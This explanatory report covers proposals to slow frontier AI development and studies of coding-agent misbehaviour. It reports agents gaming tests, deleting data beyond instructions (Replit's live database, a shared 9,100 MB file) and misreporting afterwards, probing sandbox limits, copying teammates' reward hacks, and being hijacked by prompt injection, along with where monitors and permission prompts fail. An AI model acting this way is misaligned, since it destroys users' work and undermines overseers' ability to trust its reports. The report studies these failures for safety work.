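### Legal duties on every developer

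A duty that binds every developer would remove most of the reason for exceptions based on what rivals do, because a careful company would no longer lose customers to a careless one. Existing laws impose such a duty only in part. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but a company can weaken its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could probably use its exception without breaking the law if it met the conditions it set for itself.

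Legislators also use companies' voluntary safety frameworks as a source for laws, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. A developer that weakens its framework may therefore also weaken later laws.

Amodei's November essay outlines a stricter federal law. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

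The power to block models is the hardest part to apply. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports it but expects constant disputes because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. For example, people disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and nobody had a robust test for it. Lifland would still rather let the government decide than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

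Anthropic's position on federal law has been less consistent than the essay suggests. In October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not have needed a licence, that the government would have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model, and that the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks liability alone can't make developers careful enough.

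A federal law would also not cover foreign developers. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, so one with weak safeguards could still raise the baseline risk and give American companies a reason to ask for looser rules.

### Slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His September plan began with placing evaluators inside each company. Anthropic promised to accept them regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

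Competition law makes it hard for developers to agree to slow down. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might treat the agreement like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A common slowdown would tend to keep the developers in their current ranking, and Amodei wrote that it would let them do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the idea, though both companies trailed Anthropic in coding. They may share the concern about safety, or expect a slowdown to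 protect all the large developers from newcomers.

Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The rule would directly affect coding agents. A developer could presumably sell a new agent to a bank at once, but its own researchers would have to keep using the old one. The waiting period would therefore cost the developer less in sales than delaying the release. But if only one company adopted the rule, a rival could buy the new agent and use it for AI research before the company that built it could.

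Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period and to delay a pre-training run by six weeks. Kaplan had called this kind of unilateral step senseless in February, though both measures are much smaller than the old pause. Lifland and his colleagues used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
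| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts and assume the rule covers every improvement to a model. The six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland considers all of this too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take years, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement.

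### A limit on pre-training loss

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers each adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. They would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better models have lower loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of equally likely choices, in this case four.

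Pachocki published the figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures also help competitors see how much progress OpenAI has made. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

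Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article valuable but listed three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

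Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while barely weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test, although the model may be excellent at everything else. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

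The remaining problem is that a limit on pre-training alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The problem matters most for coding agents, which already depend heavily on reinforcement learning, because the limit would push developers further in a direction that customers already reward.

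Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That closes the gap but brings back the difficulty of measuring them. Larsen and colleagues favour even the simple limit, because it would gain some time and developers could improve it later. They worry mainly that researchers would keep finding better methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly.

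### Checking that rivals have slowed down

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that developers spend on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. This could suit companies that are short of chips for their coding agents, since they would have more computing power for customers. But a developer could label research as customer work, and Dean and Larsen admit that their basic accounting method would not prevent this. They think stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%.

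Audits require companies to reveal the information they most want to keep from competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In October, Anthropic also let METR examine the speed-up of its research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival deciding whether to slow down would therefore have to trust METR's judgment without seeing that evidence.

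## How safely do the competing coding agents behave in use?

In an independent test of 20 models, the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheated, Google's newest cheated somewhat more often, and xAI's cheated in about half its runs. Being behind in coding doesn't explain this ranking well, because OpenAI had to catch up with Anthropic yet has the lowest rate. Agents also misbehave in ways such tests miss. Released products have deleted data, exposed users to attackers and contributed to an outage. An agent that behaves well alone may also cheat once it sees a teammate cheat.

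### How often agents cheat

The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched on December 1, 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's design. Each model attempts 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

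| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
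| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The open-weight models that did badly came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Small differences in the table mean little. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the gap between Opus 5.5 and Neon could be due to chance. The gap between either model and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

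Gray Swan has ties to the companies it tests. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and the firm sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and it publishes results for each environment so competitors can look for bias. But it keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, which limits what outsiders can check.

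### Other ways to count cheating

Artificial Analysis uses a narrower measure for its Coding Agent Index, counting only cheating attempts that would have passed if the cheating had gone undetected. On one set of tasks, a rule-based scanner and an AI judge check whether agents obtained the solution by forbidden means. If two agents each cheat in 20 of 100 attempts, and cheating gets the stronger agent through 15 times and the weaker one five times, their rates are 15% and 5%. A weak agent can therefore look more honest on this measure than on Gray Swan's.

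Cursor compared models' scores in a standard test environment and a stricter one to separate coding skill from access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting passed 91.2% of the time in the standard environment and 82.0% in the strict one, so about a tenth of its passes may have depended on such access. Cursor found that newer models cheated far more than older ones, though OpenAI's models did not show this increase. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on the SWE-bench Pro test. That result is more believable because Cursor had no commercial reason to publish it.

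In Gray Swan's figures, by contrast, Anthropic's newer model cheats less than its older one. Both findings can be right, because Cursor's audit covered earlier Claude models and a model has to be quite skilled to find a hidden fix. Anthropic may also have reduced cheating between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Detecting cheating is hard because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in its tasks so that a program can check whether the agent took one. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

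System cards are a poor basis for ranking agents because each developer chooses its own tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", but Anthropic and Google don't have to run the same test or report it in the same way.

### Do lagging firms' agents behave worse?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lead at coding and cheat least, but better coding doesn't always go with less cheating. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells a competing agent, tests whether a project's maintainers could accept an agent's code. It gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. Grok 4.7 scored slightly higher than Argon, yet it cheated more than two and a half times as often as any Gemini 4 model Gray Swan tested. xAI's weaker safety standards may explain Grok's cheating better than the company's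 market position does. In 2025, xAI had already released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying.

A weaker model may also cheat more because it gets stuck more often. Suppose two agents never cheat on tasks they can solve and cheat on half of those they can't. An agent that can solve 90% of the tasks will cheat on 5% of them, and one that can solve 50% will cheat on 25%, even if their developers worked equally hard on safety.

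Size is another possible explanation, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is a cheap model built for speed. But size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's Sol is also cheaper than Astra and cheated in only 1.1% of runs.

Comparing each developer with its own past avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 while OpenAI and Google were catching up, so closer competition did not stop Anthropic from improving. This fits the theory that competition mainly threatens protections for outsiders, since a customer who finds that an agent faked a result has good reason to leave. Faisal also cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, so Anthropic had safety reasons as well as commercial ones to reduce cheating.

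Gray Swan's results for other dangers don't all rank the developers in the same order. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. But they were easier than OpenAI's to misuse. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%. These differences would fit with a lagging firm spending less on protecting outsiders, but two models are far too few to establish that.

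### Failures in released products

Anthropic's own coding agent had an early failure when the company was a newcomer to the market. In March 2025, within two weeks of the preview of Claude Code, users reported that its automatic updater had damaged their computers. When the tool had been installed with administrator rights, faulty commands changed the permissions on system files, and some machines stopped working. Anthropic removed the commands and pointed users to repair instructions. A longer trial might have caught the bug, though previews are also meant to find bugs.

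Google released Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, on June 25, 2025. Two days later, the security firm Tracebit told Google that a malicious codebase could make the agent run harmful commands, including ones that steal passwords, without the user noticing. The attack worked because the agent checked too loosely whether the user had already approved a command, and because its display could hide what it was running. Google fixed both problems in a new version on July 25. Tracebit reported no victims. No public evidence shows that Google cut its security review short, but it is reasonable to suspect that Google rushed the release, because it was trying to catch up with Claude Code and an outsider found the flaw in only two days.

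The best-known case of deleted data involved Replit, which builds its agent on other developers' models. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an app and had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent only plans. Separating the databases is standard practice in software, and Replit began introducing it within days, so it could probably have done so earlier. It is not known whether Replit had delayed this in order to grow faster.

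Amazon's case is the only one of the four that caused an outage, and the company disputes the role of AI in it. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Kiro normally asks for permission first, but the engineer involved had broader access than expected. Amazon called the incident a user error that could have happened with any tool, and began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems. The newspaper also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, which shows pressure to use agents but doesn't establish that the pressure caused this mistake.

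Users have also reported many less prominent failures. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI model sorted the reports, and nobody verified the events. The model labelled 622 as destructive actions, 237 as unauthorised access and 45 as tampering with tests. It rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and almost 79% as minor or negligible. These counts can't show which agent is safest, because popular products attract more complaints and nobody counted the sessions that went well.

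### Sandboxes, permission prompts and logs

Most of these failures would have done less harm if the agent had had less access. A sandbox confines an agent to certain files and connections. A permission prompt asks the user before the agent does something outside its normal scope, such as opening files in another folder. A log records what the agent did for later review. Companies care about such controls. Google, for example, placed security restrictions on Claude Code.

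*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) shows why a sandbox matters even if nobody is attacking the agent. Gui gave Claude Opus 4.8 and eight models from Chinese developers 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large open-source projects. The agents could read the code but not change it, and had no internet connection. When they got stuck, nearly all the models looked for the answer instead of working it out. They usually started with the project's version history, where a later fix might have been left by mistake. Some went on to the raw storage beneath that history, then searched the whole disk and tested the limits of the sandbox.

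The sandbox contained the search, and there was nothing to find. On a programmer's computer, the same search would have reached private files, other codebases and passwords. Some of the searching may have been innocent, since engineers also look through installed software for ordinary reasons. Gui argues, plausibly, that models learned to search this way from practice tasks that leaked their answers, but the experiment did not test this. If Gui is right, a developer that rushes to assemble practice tasks could end up with an agent that is less trustworthy as well as less skilled.

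Programmers want safe agents but dislike being interrupted. If an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes about 17 minutes, and a busy user will soon stop. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but someone who nearly always clicks "yes" will easily miss a harmful one. Claude Code also has a setting, with "dangerously" in its name, that skips permission prompts altogether.

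There are better ways to reduce the interruptions. Anthropic found that a sandbox cut prompts by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer has to ask about actions that can't do damage. In the example, that leaves 16 requests a day, which take the user under three minutes. Anthropic later added a mode in which an AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In its own test, this model missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The mode is safer than no check at all, but much riskier than having a careful person read every prompt.

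Competition affects how much isolation users accept. When OpenAI moved Codex from the cloud to the laptop, it gave up some isolation for the convenience customers wanted and had to rely on a sandbox instead. A vendor that refused to do this would probably have lost those customers. Because users can easily switch agents, a vendor whose agent asks for permission too often also risks losing them.

Prompts help least when an attacker has misled the agent and the user sees nothing wrong. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several developers. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent through prompt injection without the user noticing. All 13 frontier models tested were vulnerable.

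Logs are more promising, provided someone reads them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case, though often only after the harm was done, such as the deletion of a database.

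### Cheating that spreads among agents

Developers now offer teams of agents as well as single ones, for example in Grok Build and Antigravity. A team has more chances for something to go wrong. If 256 agents did one run each, and each independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, the chance of at least one cheating would be 87%. The effect on the team's work would then depend on how the other agents reacted to the cheating.

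*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

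Agents working in a team could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat on their own, without seeing an example.

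Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent could still see the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34% of these agents cheated. A team of agents that check one another's code could therefore catch a cheat and still spread it. One reason may be that the record still shows a method that works.

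Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share ended at 12%. Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

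It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Anthropic's agents are not always better in teams, however. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from its teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so the percentages would probably differ in a real company.

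Vaid recommends that companies using teams of agents accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and make sure that warnings reach the team before that point. In the shipping example, the shop would hide some of its tests from the agents and run them before adding any change to the shared codebase. This takes extra time and computing power on every task, and the team would look slower than one that accepts whatever passes the visible tests.
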